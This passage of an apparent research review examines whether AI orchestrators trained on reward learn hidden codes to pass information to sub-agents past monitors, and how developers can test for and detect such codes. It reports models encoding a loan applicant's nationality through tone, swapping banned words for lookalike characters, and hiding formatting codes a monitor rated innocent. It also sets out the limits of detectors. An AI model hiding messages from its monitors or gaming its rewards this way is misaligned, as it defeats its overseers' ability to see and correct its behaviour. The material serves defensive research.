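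When training changed how the sender chose captions but not how either agent processed images, the receiver was right 88% of the time and people were right 92% of the time. When training also changed how both agents processed images, the receiver improved to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one round the sender chose the caption "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the receiver picked the right scene.

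Lazaridou and colleagues call this *pragmatic drift*. It is close to a hidden code, and a check for fluency or truth would not catch it. As in the sentence game between language models, limiting the sender to approved sentences did not prevent private meanings. But this experiment depended on a receiver whose weights could change to suit the sender.

### What a fixed receiver prevents

Lazaridou and colleagues also trained senders with a fixed receiver, a small network that had learned beforehand to respond to informative human captions. They compared several kinds of sender, including two that adjusted the captioning model itself and two that only learned to choose among 20 captions a fixed model had written. All the figures are for the harder pairs of images, where guessing would score 50%.

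| How the sender learned | People, after training with a learning receiver | People, after training with the fixed receiver | Fixed receiver, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, with a penalty for drifting | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Reward and captioning practice together | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Choosing among captions | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Choosing with its own model of the receiver | 86% | 87% | 88% |

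Three of the four senders were easier for people to understand after training with the fixed receiver. Yet all four scored higher with that receiver than with people, by up to 12 points. Ordinary captions from the untuned captioning model had scored 73% to 77% with the fixed receiver and 77% to 78% with people, so the receiver had no such lead before training. If the researchers collected 400 judgments for each sender, as they did in the earlier runs, sampling error in the human scores would be about two points. The most likely explanation is that the senders had found features that affected the receiver more than they affected people. The gap was smallest for the sender that built its own model of the receiver.

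Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, draw a similar conclusion from earlier research. They write that a fixed receiver largely prevents words from changing their meaning, but that a sender can still exploit oddities in how the receiver behaves. Their own experiment used a frozen language model as the receiver, with no observer. The sender summarized a passage, and the receiver had to answer a question using only the summary. To stop the sender from copying out the whole passage, they deducted a penalty for length:

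score = (1 − *λ*) × answer quality − *λ* × (summary length / passage length)

With *λ* at 0.2, cutting a summary from half the passage's length to 30% reduces the length penalty by 0.04. This is worth doing if answer quality falls by less than 0.05 on its scale from 0 to 1. The sender learned to write in a telegraphic style, leaving out small words such as articles. When the researchers instead penalized text to which the receiver assigned low probability, the grammar stayed close to that of the original model. An ordinary length penalty can therefore produce odd writing that isn't a code, and if reviewers come to expect such writing, a real code could be harder to notice.

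Among the small experiments, *Know your audience* (Singh, Saxe and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a trained sender with a fixed receiver and an observer. The researchers trained a sender to caption images for two frozen receivers. Both were copies of the same image-matching model, but the second saw altered images, for example in grayscale. The sender's reward was 1 if only the first receiver identified the target, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise. The second receiver acted as the observer, but it could not flag or block anything.

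The sender learned the difference between the two receivers from the reward alone. For pictures of clothing in eight colors, it stopped naming the garments and wrote captions such as "yellow". The second receiver's accuracy fell to chance (25% with three distractors). The captions remained close to normal English in structure, as measured by an independent language model.

This result shows that a sender can learn to inform one frozen model and not another. People can easily see that the captions are about color, so it doesn't show that the sender can hide anything from them. The sender exploited something the second receiver could not see, but a monitor in a real system usually reads the same text as the receiver and may know as much.

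Singh and colleagues' results on everyday photographs suggest two precautions. The first is to train for long enough. For most of the first 20,000 training steps, the sender tried different strategies with little success, then abruptly switched to captions made up entirely of colors, a change that a short run would have missed. The second is to record each receiver's accuracy as well as the difference between the two. By the end, both receivers were much less accurate than at the start, and the reward had gone up only because the second receiver's accuracy had fallen more.

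A sender trained only on the clothing pictures also used more color words for everyday photographs, so changing the task may not remove a code that a sender has already learned.

### Setting up the experiment

A sensible first experiment is to train both the sender and the receiver. If no code forms, the game may be too hard or the settings wrong, so a failure with a frozen receiver would mean little. If a code does form, the developer can check that the planned tests detect it, then freeze the receiver and repeat the game. A code that still appears with a frozen receiver is more relevant to an orchestrator than one that needs both sides to adapt.

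If the real orchestrator learns only from the reward, the sender in the experiment should too. Some experiments instead pass error signals back through the receiver, so the sender can learn from them how to change its message to get a different response. Noukhovitch and colleagues avoided this because it would have given the sender an unfair advantage over a competing receiver. It would also exaggerate the risk when the receiver is a rented model, because the sender's training cannot reach that model's internals.

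Training with several frozen receivers reduces the average benefit of a code that depends on one model's quirks, but not of a code based on associations that all the receivers share. For example, if a phrasing raises accuracy by 0.35 with one receiver and has no effect with three others, a sender paired with all four equally often gains less than 0.09 on average.

The observer's opportunities to learn need as much thought as the sender's. A code that defeats a fixed observer might not defeat one that keeps learning. In an experiment, a learning observer can train on the correct answers, but the reviewer of a real log may not have them. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues) used machine translation without paired examples to decipher codes from referential games between learning agents. An observer that learns this way better represents a reviewer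 who has only the messages.

Several comparison runs are needed to interpret the result:

1. Run the untrained sender with the frozen receiver. Whatever it already conveys is not a product of training.
2. Train a sender that cannot see the private information. Any gain in this run should not count toward a code.
3. Train a sender without the observer's penalty. If private meanings appear only when the penalty is present, the penalty is probably what drives the sender to hide them.
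4. Repeat the message-swapping test with messages from other rounds, to check that the receiver is using them at all.

Each version also needs repeated runs from different random starting points. Lee and colleagues ran each joint system three times, Singh and colleagues five times, and Vital and colleagues ten. If a set-up produces a code in one run out of five, the chance of missing it is 51% with three runs, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Getting that chance below 5% takes 14 runs.

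## Testing whether a language model learns a code in training

An orchestrator can write fluently before its training starts, so its developer needs to know whether reward alone will teach it to give ordinary sentences a second meaning. In most training experiments, the researchers supply the code, and in a few they tell the model to invent one. The fewest experiments test whether a code appears without anyone asking for it, which is the main concern for an orchestrator.

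### A reward for being decoded without raising suspicion

In the basic test, the developer gives the model a random private value and a writing task, such as explaining the answer to a word problem. The model earns reward when a reader recovers the value from the text, but the reward falls if a monitor finds the text suspicious. The value must be unrelated to the writing task, or the reader could guess it from the subject.

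Schulz and colleagues ran the most detailed version. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, to hide a series of two-way values in its answers to word problems. In the main runs, the prompt described the code, which used text formatting, and a program decoded the answers. The monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer's suspiciousness *s* from 1 to 10. The researchers also switched off the model's private reasoning, so that a failure could not come from poor control over its scratchpad. The reward was

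*R* = 0.1 × *f* + *a* × *d*, with *d* = 1 − (1 − *c*) × (*s* − 1)/9

Here *f* is 1 if the answer has the right format, *a* is the share of hidden values that the program decodes correctly, and *d* is the monitor's discount. The constant *c* is the lowest value *d* can reach, which was 0.1 in the main runs.

With these settings, a perfectly decoded answer that the monitor rates 4 earns a reward of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. An innocent answer, from which the program guesses half the values correctly, earns 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The two rewards are equal when the monitor rates the coded answer 6. A code that looks somewhat odd can therefore still earn more than innocent guessing, and the model can make it less conspicuous later. For one writing task, Schulz and colleagues set *c* to 0.5, so that a perfect code never earned less than innocent guessing, even at a rating of 10.

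The decoding program is in effect a fixed receiver with the complete code built in, so these runs show how fast a sender learns, but not whether a real sub-agent could read the sender's output. To test a particular system, the developer would replace the program with the actual frozen sub-agent, give it its normal job and tell it nothing about a code. The share *a* would then be the decoded accuracy *J*.

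The monitor needs its own test on texts that the developer already knows do or don't contain hidden information. GPT-5-mini gave a rating of 3 or lower to 94% to 99% of ordinary answers, and to at most 4% of answers that began with the private values written out as digits or arbitrary words. Answers with the formatting code from the main runs got a low rating 91% of the time. This fell to 64% with a question that mentioned hidden information, but that test used other texts, which may explain part of the drop. GPT-5-mini did not know the code in any of these tests. A person might well have noticed the odd formatting, and a monitor with a description of the code could have decoded it.

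### Passing a message and hiding a calculation

The Qwen model learned to pass messages with near-perfect accuracy within about 100 training steps of 64 attempts each, or roughly 6,400 attempts. The monitor's average rating fell from 2.6 to 1.1 during training, so the model kept the code while making its text look more normal.

Hiding a calculation was much harder than hiding a message. The model had to track a state with two possible values through five updates and hide the five resulting states in its answer. After 760 training steps, its accuracy was only 69%, with chance at 50%. The monitor's discount was the same as for messages, so pressure to produce innocent-looking answers does not explain why calculations were harder to hide.

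The model hid the first state correctly but was near chance from the third onward. Working out the first two states internally and guessing the other three would give an accuracy of (2 + 3 × 0.5)/5 = 70%. Schulz and colleagues infer that the model was calculating a couple of states internally and then writing them down, which is only messaging. To go further, it would have had to read back its own hidden values and build on them.

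The researchers suspect that the task is difficult because the model must read the last hidden value, update it, hide the new one and continue the cover text all at once. The model learned encoded reasoning, which needs no cover text, almost immediately. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

Training on examples narrowed the gap between hidden calculation and messaging but did not eliminate it. The researchers trained six models on finished texts that already contained the code. When the models learned hidden calculation, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging, and in several cases they never learned it. On one hidden calculation task, the Qwen model hid fewer than 10% of complete sequences correctly until about step 9,500, then passed 90% within about 900 more steps. A developer who stopped that run at step 9,000 would have reported that the model could not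 do the task.

### A writing task with room to hide things

The result changed when the writing task contained many arbitrary choices. Schulz and colleagues asked the model to solve a packing problem by trying several random selections of items and keeping the best. The problem doesn't determine which selections to try, so the choices can carry information without affecting the answer. The researchers again supplied the code. After about 20 training steps, the Qwen model tracked a state through nine updates with 100% accuracy.

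In that run, the reward covered all nine hidden values. Orchestrators are usually rewarded only for the outcome, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test with a reward for the final state only. The monitor's discount stayed the same.

| Model size | What earned reward | Result | Monitor's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | Each of the nine hidden values | 100% within about 20 steps | Fell from 3.3 to 1.2 |
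| 35 billion | Final answer only | Around chance for all 40 steps, averaging 54% | Not a test of hiding, since no code formed |
| 397 billion | Final answer only | 100% by step 30 | 5.2 over the run, about 4 at the end |

The second reward is harder to learn from. Suppose a model handles each update correctly 80% of the time. Every mistake flips the state, so after *n* updates the state is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ. After nine updates this is 50.5%, and a reward for the final answer barely distinguishes the model from one that guesses. The average over all nine states is 58%, which is far enough above chance for training to improve the model.

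The larger model learned to hide all nine intermediate states, although it received no direct reward for doing so. This is a warning for developers who assume that an outcome reward is too crude to teach covert reasoning. But the prompt still described the code, so the model did not have to discover it. Its text was fairly conspicuous when training stopped, though the monitor's ratings were still falling. Each row of the table reports one run, so the results are little evidence of how often a repeat would succeed.

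A model can reach high accuracy without using its hidden values, so Schulz and colleagues changed one value partway through and let the model continue. In the two successful runs in the table, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error, so the model was mostly reading its own code. In some models trained on examples, errors in the first three or four positions had much less effect, because the model could recalculate those states internally. A test with only three or four updates therefore cannot show whether a model is reading its hidden values or calculating the states internally.

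### Why earlier tests found less

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Artur Zolkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested existing models by prompting them, without training them. It reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a state with two possible values slightly better when told to hide its reasoning in an ordinary answer. The model's accuracy was about 75.6% with the most successful kind of code and 72.1% without a code. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability.

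Two of the seven models improved, by 12.1 and 8.5 percentage points, but the instructions for hiding the reasoning also explained the state-tracking task in more detail than the comparison prompt did. Once Schulz and colleagues gave both prompts the same explanation, the gains fell to 4.7 and 4.4 points. A larger follow-up confirmed gains of that size, but the hidden values in the texts were no more accurate than chance, so the code did not cause the gains. The researchers think the instruction may have prompted the models to take the task one step at a time.

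Newer models did not give very different results on ordinary questions. Several could pass a hidden message from a prompt alone, but none of the eight that Schulz and colleagues tested got a clear benefit from hidden reasoning on the harder of their two calculations. On the packing problem, GPT-5.5 reached 92% after 24 updates, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything. The other eight models in that comparison lost track of the state. The writing task therefore matters at least as much as the model. In the 35-billion-parameter Qwen runs, reward training did not make up for an inconvenient task.

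### Codes that a model designs when told to

In another set of runs, Schulz and colleagues told the Qwen model to design its own code before using it. The model learned to pass ten hidden values with 99% accuracy within 140 training steps, but its accuracy on hidden calculation stayed between 54% and 59%, even after 280 steps. An awkward code chosen by the researchers was evidently not the only reason the model had trouble with hidden calculation.

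Schulz and colleagues do not say whether the reader in these runs, which was the same model in a fresh context, kept its original weights or was updated along with the sender. If its weights were frozen, the messaging run shows that a trained sender can get messages past a monitor to a fixed language model. If they were updated, the sender and reader may have adapted to each other. Anyone who wants to use the result as evidence about frozen sub-agents would need to check the training code first.

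The reader's weights were frozen, but the sender's description told it how to decode the text, which a sub-agent normally isn't told. The vision-language agents that Carmeli and colleagues instructed to be covert also invented a code, but they did so without training, and many of their messages looked strange. There is therefore some evidence that models can invent a code during training when told to, but it is thin and comes from one fairly small model.

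### Codes that nobody asked for

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, found a code in an experiment whose instructions never mentioned hiding anything. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarize the relevant facts about an invented loan applicant, then accept or reject the loan after reading only its own summary. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash served as the monitor and deducted reward if the summary mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality.

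The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. The best possible average reward without nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The trained model scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for applicants of one nationality than for those of the other. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The model's score dropped sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. All five runs used the same artificial task, and the hidden message conveyed only which of two nationalities an applicant had.

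The model that read the summaries was also the one in training, so this experiment alone does not show that a frozen receiver could read them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave the same summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and measured how much worse it did:

(trained model's score − frozen model's score) / trained model's score

Early in training, the gap between the trained and frozen models' scores was small, so the code worked on a model that had never adapted to it. The gap later grew to about 0.5 as the trained model developed a version of the code that it could decode better than the frozen model could. If the trained model's score was close to 1 by then, the frozen model's was about 0.5, which corresponds to 75% correct decisions. That is above the 70% possible without information about nationality, so the frozen model was probably still decoding part of the message.

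In a further experiment, the reward for the summary came from the frozen receiver's decision. The sender quickly learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, and the receiver acted on it. This setup is very close to training an orchestrator against a frozen sub-agent. The receiver had no record of past summaries to learn from, but it already treated a doubtful description as a reason to refuse a loan. It also came from the same model family as the sender, and the study did not include an unrelated receiver. The receiver's decision seems to have replaced the monitor's rating in this run. If so, the sender had no observer to avoid.

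Another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments failed to produce a lasting code. Two agents took part in a series of auctions and could have profited by agreeing which of them would win each one at a low price. During training they tried open agreements, hints and opening bids that encoded how much they were willing to pay. The agents earned more when they used these methods, but both abandoned them and went back to bidding up to their limits. The experiment had no monitor. The researchers blame the failure on the difficulty of training two agents at once over long games. Freezing one of them would remove part of that difficulty.

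Dineen and colleagues also saw codes form against instructions, but through memory of earlier rounds, without training. The evidence for unrequested codes between a trained sender and a frozen language model therefore comes mainly from the loan task. That task shows directly that such a code can form, but it doesn't establish how often one would form in ordinary work.

### Whether the monitor's penalty is to blame

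In the loan task, the penalty seems to give the model an incentive to hide the applicant's nationality. If the monitor's deduction and the decision reward count equally, a summary that openly states the nationality loses at least 0.7, so it earns at most 0.3 even when every decision is right. Ignoring nationality earns 0.4, and conveying it in a hidden code can earn 1.

A mistake in one experiment showed that this explanation is incomplete. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so Gemini earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still avoided mentioning nationality and conveyed it through tone. The likely reason is that Gemini already tended to avoid the subject before this training, so it rarely mentioned nationality and the training had little to reinforce. A hidden code can therefore develop even if the developer leaves the monitor out of the reward,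 when the sender's earlier training discourages it from stating the information openly.

Penalizing particular words has a clearer effect. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve problems in a written scratchpad and deducted reward for using words on a forbidden list. The prompt did not suggest hiding anything. The model read its own scratchpad, so there was no fixed receiver, and the monitor was only a program that searched for the listed words.

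In a multiplication task, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote a word in place of the forbidden symbol. When the researchers banned that word and several others, it switched to a different notation. They then banned about 70 alternatives, and it used a lookalike character that was not on the list. A person would have understood every version, and nothing disguised the text as being about another subject, so Schulz and colleagues class the result as encoded reasoning.

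In a second task, the model had to work out which side of a coin faced up after a series of flips. It replaced the two forbidden words with arbitrary letters, which differed between runs. To test whether the letters mattered, Skaf and colleagues started the model's reasoning with the same letter on every problem. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing, but stayed at 98% with a neutral opening that contained no letter. The model was therefore relying on the letters to solve the problem.

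The substitutes did not appear easily. Of the three final runs on the coin task, only one settled on them within six hours. The researchers had also arranged the training to help:

- They introduced the penalties gradually, after the model had started learning the task, because a model that could already solve it found substitutes more easily.
- They deducted 2 points from answers of 30 tokens or fewer, so the model could not avoid the penalty by leaving its scratchpad empty.
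- They set the deduction at 1 − e^(−*kn*) for *n* forbidden words. With *k* at 0.075, as in the coin task, removing the last forbidden word saves about 0.072, while going from 20 to 19 saves about 0.017. The model therefore gained most by removing the final few.

In a third task, about the beliefs of characters in stories, training penalized the model for using the characters' names. The model learned to replace them with nicknames and other stand-ins, and it also replaced names that had never appeared in training. It had learned to avoid names in general, so a longer list of forbidden words might not have stopped the substitutions.

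Similarly, if a developer penalizes an orchestrator for instructions that contain certain sensitive terms, the orchestrator may switch to other terms that the sub-agent understands equally well. The word lists in these experiments were much easier to evade than a language model monitor would be, but the monitor in the loan task was a language model, and it missed signals carried by tone.

### Training that removes the incentive

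MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) changes which rewards train each stage of a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also trains the loan summary that precedes it. Farquhar and colleagues instead trained the summary only on the monitor's rating and the decision only on whether it was right. This removed the reward for writing summaries that helped the second stage use nationality. The model scored about 0.4, the most it could get honestly, and changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected its score.

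Removing credit for later effects worked without anyone detecting the code. But almost all of an orchestrator's reward depends on what its sub-agents do later, so this change would remove most of its training signal. Someone would have to judge each instruction in advance and reward it if it seemed likely to help. Farquhar and colleagues call this approval, and it limits the orchestrator to plans whose value the judge can foresee. They expected some loss of performance and advised against using the method for the systems of early 2025.

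Approval also has to be independent of the outcome. Testing each instruction on a frozen sub-agent and approving those that work would make approval depend on the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues did this when they rewarded summaries according to the frozen model's decisions, and the code returned.

Another option is to improve the model's instructions instead of training its weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used one language model to rewrite the instructions of another according to how much reward the second model earned. They compared this with training the second model's weights on the same rewards. All their tasks had a loophole that let the model earn reward for behavior its designers would not want. In one, the model earned reward for agreeing with a user's delusions, but only if the user's history showed that they trusted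 AI.

When the model learned to exploit a loophole, the improved instructions usually described the trick in plain language. Models with trained weights mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. A language model acting as a monitor could therefore catch the behavior more often by reading the instructions than by reading the reasoning. Deleting the offending passages also reduced the unwanted behavior and kept some of the legitimate improvement. Training the weights took 20 to 160 times as many attempts as improving the instructions.

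Biddulph and Carroll did not test for hidden codes, and their tasks had no separate receiver. In most runs, they asked the rewriting model to look for loopholes, although the advantage seemed to hold without that request. The instructions were readable because a language model wrote them in ordinary prose, unlike the gibberish prompts that Deng et al. and Melamed et al. obtained.

This approach would put much of what an orchestrator learns about delegation into a document that the developer can read. A rule such as "describe the applicant more doubtfully if they are English" would be easy to notice there, but if it were learned in the weights, it would show only as a slight change of tone across many messages. The developer would still have to check the messages, because a model can follow a habit that its instructions don't mention.

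## Looking for a code in the messages

A developer who has a log of an orchestrator's instructions can search it for a code without running the sub-agents again. Some searches need only the text, while others need the orchestrator's weights, which the developer also has. None of these searches measures the steganographic gap, because the gap depends on what different readers do with a message.

### Comparing the messages with ordinary text

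The cheapest test is to check whether the messages differ statistically from innocent ones. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, built a definition of security on this comparison. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability of message *m* in innocent text and *Q*(*m*) its probability when the sender is hiding something. The hiding is *ε*-secure if

*D* = Σₘ *P*(*m*) log₂ [*P*(*m*)/*Q*(*m*)] ≤ *ε*

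*D* is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case an observer can do no better than guess. If *D* is at most *ε*, an observer who never accuses innocent text must miss at least a share 2^(−*ε*) of the coded messages, which is 93% when *ε* is 0.1. But evidence adds up over a long log. If the sender hides something in each of 100 independent messages, the minimum chance of missing it falls to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%.

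The result is a theorem that assumes the observer knows both distributions. Cachin acknowledged how much depends on this assumption. For example, if innocent messages were random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly secure under the definition, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

A newly trained orchestrator has no clean reference distribution. Its writing from before training is unsuitable because training on a reward changes how a model writes whether or not a code forms. For example, the sender that Stöpler and colleagues trained with a length penalty dropped articles, so a comparison with ordinary English would probably have flagged most of its summaries. The trained orchestrator's own messages can't serve as the reference either, since they would contain any code it had learned.

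The closest match would be an orchestrator trained on the same jobs without access to the private information. Because training runs also differ by chance, the developer would need several of these orchestrators, each requiring a full training run, to learn how much difference is normal.

Comparing the sender with itself takes fewer resources. The developer gives it the same tasks twice, changing only the private fact, and trains a simple classifier to predict the fact from the messages. On 400 fresh messages, with two equally common values, the classifier would rarely exceed 55% accuracy by chance. A higher score shows that the messages carry information about the fact, and the test requires no assumption about what ordinary text looks like. However, the developer has to guess which fact to vary, and the classifier may miss the pattern. A high score could also occur because the sender states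 the fact openly, or because the messages leak it in a way the receiver does not use.

### Asking a model whether a message looks suspicious

A language model can read each message and rate how odd it seems. This works well on clumsy codes. Tailor and colleagues tested such a monitor on prompted models. For five of the six kinds of pattern in Gemini's answers, it rated coded text as more suspicious than innocent text in 93% to 100% of comparisons, although one of the five had only 14 innocent texts. For the sixth, a pattern in first letters, it did so in 72%.

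A monitor can rank texts well and still catch few of the bad ones when false alarms have to be rare. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) had groups of three to eight agents, all copies of one language model, discuss a decision for four rounds. Some agents had secret instructions to push the group toward the wrong option. The agents' weights were fixed in the main runs. Two language models acted as observers, and one of them was the same model that played the agents. With a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent discussions, one observer caught 10% of the attempts before the group voted and the other caught 25%.

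The observers may have missed collusion because the messages they saw contained little evidence of it, not because they read them badly. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the wrong option in public, and groups of colluders also had a private channel that the observers could not see. The same observers ranked colluding groups above innocent ones in 67% of comparisons before the vote and in 97% after it, when the votes had revealed the collusion. A developer who wants to know how well a monitor reads an orchestrator's instructions should test it before it sees what the sub-agents did.

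Codes that look like normal behavior are the hardest for this kind of monitor to detect. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) had language models with fixed weights play blackjack, and instructed some of them to share card-counting information through public signals. Even strong Claude models could not tell transcripts of these games from transcripts of honest ones unless they saw examples of that kind of signal. When Claude Sonnet saw examples of collusion in committee discussions instead, it caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

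Harmless oddities cause false alarms. The monitor that Schulz and colleagues used rated 1% to 6% of ordinary answers above 3 on its ten-point scale. The rate would probably be higher for an orchestrator, whose training may have given it odd habits unrelated to any code.

### Searching for known kinds of pattern

A program can check every message for a specific pattern without the counting errors that language models make. Tailor and colleagues ran such programs on 7,200 texts, 400 for each combination of three models and six encoding rules. The programs were given the hidden phrase and tested whether they could rebuild it from the text.

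The original programs, which covered the most direct way of following each rule, recovered the phrase from 3,331 texts. Under one rule, they recovered no phrases from Gemini's 400 texts, although Gemini itself could read back 331 of them. After examining the texts, the researchers added six procedures to detect patterns in word lengths and first letters that the instructions had not specified. These procedures recovered the phrase from another 706 texts, 675 of them written by Gemini.

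| Model that wrote the texts | Phrase found by original programs | Phrase found by wider set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 42.8% | 71.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.4% | 49.8% |

Gemini went from last to first although its texts had not changed. A developer who had used the original programs to choose the model least likely to hide messages would have picked the one that hid them most.

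To check for coincidences, the researchers paired 1,500 of the texts with unrelated phrases, and the added procedures found no matches. That is reassuring for phrases, which are long enough to be distinctive, but an orchestrator's private fact may be a yes or no, which makes chance matches common. If a program tries 1,000 patterns on ten messages, each with a yes-or-no fact behind it, about one pattern will fit all ten by luck. With 20 messages, the expected number falls to about 0.001. Real codes are rarely perfect, so a useful search has to tolerate some errors, which produces more chance matches. The developer should then retest any promising pattern on messages that the search did not use.

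Exact matching also misses codes that the sender applies with mistakes. Two of the rules specified which sentences should begin with the letters of the phrase. In 294 of the 2,400 texts written under these rules, the letters were not all in the right places but the decoder still recovered the phrase.

### What a decoder's success proves

Researchers often measure hidden communication by whether a decoder returns the right phrase. Tailor and colleagues found that this score can be wrong in both directions. In 168 texts, the programs could rebuild the phrase but the decoder failed to, even though it had the encoding rule and was the same model that wrote the text. A developer who relied on the decoder would have recorded these as failed attempts to hide a message. Different models also recovered very different numbers of phrases from identical texts.

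The edit test showed the opposite error. After 44 of 58 one-character changes, Gemini still returned the original phrase, such as "media molds us" when the text now encoded "meeia molds us". Ordinary scoring would count all 44 as successful recoveries, even though the text no longer encoded the original phrase.

Gemini's answers depended on the text. When the researchers reworded a text but kept its hidden phrase, Gemini returned the phrase in 59 of 60 cases. They also compared 22 pairs of edits that changed the text by similar amounts. In each pair, one edit kept the phrase and the other replaced it. Gemini gave the right phrase for both edits in 21 pairs.

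A high recovery score means that enough of the pattern is present for a good guess, but the pattern may not be intact. When the score falls, the pattern may be gone or just harder to read. Checking the same texts with a program helps distinguish these cases, if the program tests for the right pattern.

### Reading the sender's internal activity

Developers can also examine an orchestrator's internal activations as it writes. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested whether this could reveal reasoning that a reader cannot follow. They used examples rather than a reward to train a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in a simple letter-substitution cipher and then answer in English. The experiment had no separate receiver, and the observer was an automatic decoding process that did not know the cipher.

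The process relied on the *logit lens*. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's result becomes a word. The logit lens converts an earlier layer's result into a word in the same way. Here, it often produced the English word that the model was about to write in cipher, and it worked best around layer 58 of 80.

Fang and Marks applied the lens to the model's reasoning on 50 two-step questions, such as finding the capital of the state where a famous person was born. They dropped repeated words, and a small language model turned the remaining fragments into readable paragraphs. A larger model graded the paragraphs against the true reasoning. The reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and keeping only words the lens read with high confidence improved them further.

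The test was easy in two respects. The training was light and used translations of the model's own earlier reasoning, so the model may have kept working in English internally. Fang and Marks warn that a code learned from a reward might not map onto English so neatly. Any reader could also see that the text was in cipher. If an orchestrator hid a code in ordinary English, the lens might return much the same English. It might also show the private fact where the wording depends on it, but the experiment did not test this.

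Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then tested them on the blackjack games. On each of the four open models they tried, the best way of combining the agents' probe scores ranked colluding games above honest ones in at least 99% of comparisons.

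Mohsin and Rahman showed that such probes mostly detect the instruction to collude. They added agents that received the same instruction but refused it, and a probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues could not distinguish them from colluders. A probe trained with refusers among its examples separated the two groups perfectly. But when the researchers removed the instruction from the agents' input, that probe ranked the colluder above the refuser in only 61% of comparisons. An orchestrator with an emergent code receives no such instruction, so a probe cannot detect one.

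There is some evidence that probes can also detect a goal that exists only in the weights. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents on replies from colluders that had acted on instructions to collude, whether or not they succeeded, and gave these agents prompts that never mentioned collusion. The probe ranked them above agents with harmless fine-tuning in 99.5% of comparisons. But it did no better than chance on another team's recordings of agents that had begun to collude openly without being told to, while a simple word-count classifier reached 89%. Rose and colleagues had only partial success applying their probes to uninstructed collusion.

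A developer could instead train a probe to find the private fact, but the probe would probably find it whether or not the messages convey it, because the orchestrator knows the fact. A more informative test is to remove the probe's signal from the orchestrator's internal activity while it writes, then check whether the messages still vary with the fact. Mohsin and Rahman did something similar with their collusion probe. Removing its signal cut the colluders' success rate from 41% to 26%, while removing a random signal had no such effect.

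### Comparing many agents and many runs

A code too faint to find in one conversation may show up across thousands. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) presents a detector for agents that belong to different companies, none of which can inspect the others' models. The detector looks for a statistical link between agents' messages and later outcomes over repeated runs, and tests whether the link disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled. It also measures unusual wording, the timing of messages and the order in which agents use tools. A final program combines these signals and sets its threshold using runs known to contain no collusion.

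Ghanem plans to test the detector against agents that keep revising their code to evade it, with changes to their prompts but not their weights. He labels every figure in the paper's tables of detection rates an illustrative placeholder, so the method has no measured error rates yet.

The paper's theoretical limit doesn't depend on those figures. For any detector that sees only the messages and other traces,

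detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(*D*/2)

where *D* is Cachin's measure calculated with natural logarithms. If *D* is 0.005 for each decision, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 6% of cases. Pooling 100 independent messages raises *D* to 0.5 and the limit to 51%. This is only a ceiling, and an actual detector may do much worse.

The same arithmetic explains why Ghanem expects colluders to escape detection by spreading a message over several sessions. A detector that starts afresh with each session never accumulates enough evidence. The proposed remedy is to link each agent's sessions and analyze them together. A developer can also pool the logs of all copies of a trained orchestrator, since the copies probably share any code they use. Logs from different stages of training should stay separate, because the code may have changed between stages.

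### How many flags would be false alarms

Suppose an orchestrator writes 100,000 messages and one in every thousand contains a code, giving 100 coded messages and 99,900 uncoded ones. The table applies detection rates from Mohsin and Rahman to these messages. This is only an illustration, because their rates are for whole discussions rather than single messages.

| Monitor | Coded messages caught | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
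|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the text | 25% | 1% | 25 | 999 | 98% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% | 1% | 86 | 999 | 92% |
| Same probe, stricter threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 59% |

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the language model's 1,024 flagged messages would need about 85 hours, and would have to recognize the code in the 25 that contain one. Replacing the language model with a much better detector barely helps. Using the stricter threshold helps far more, even though it misses more codes, because almost all the messages contain no code.

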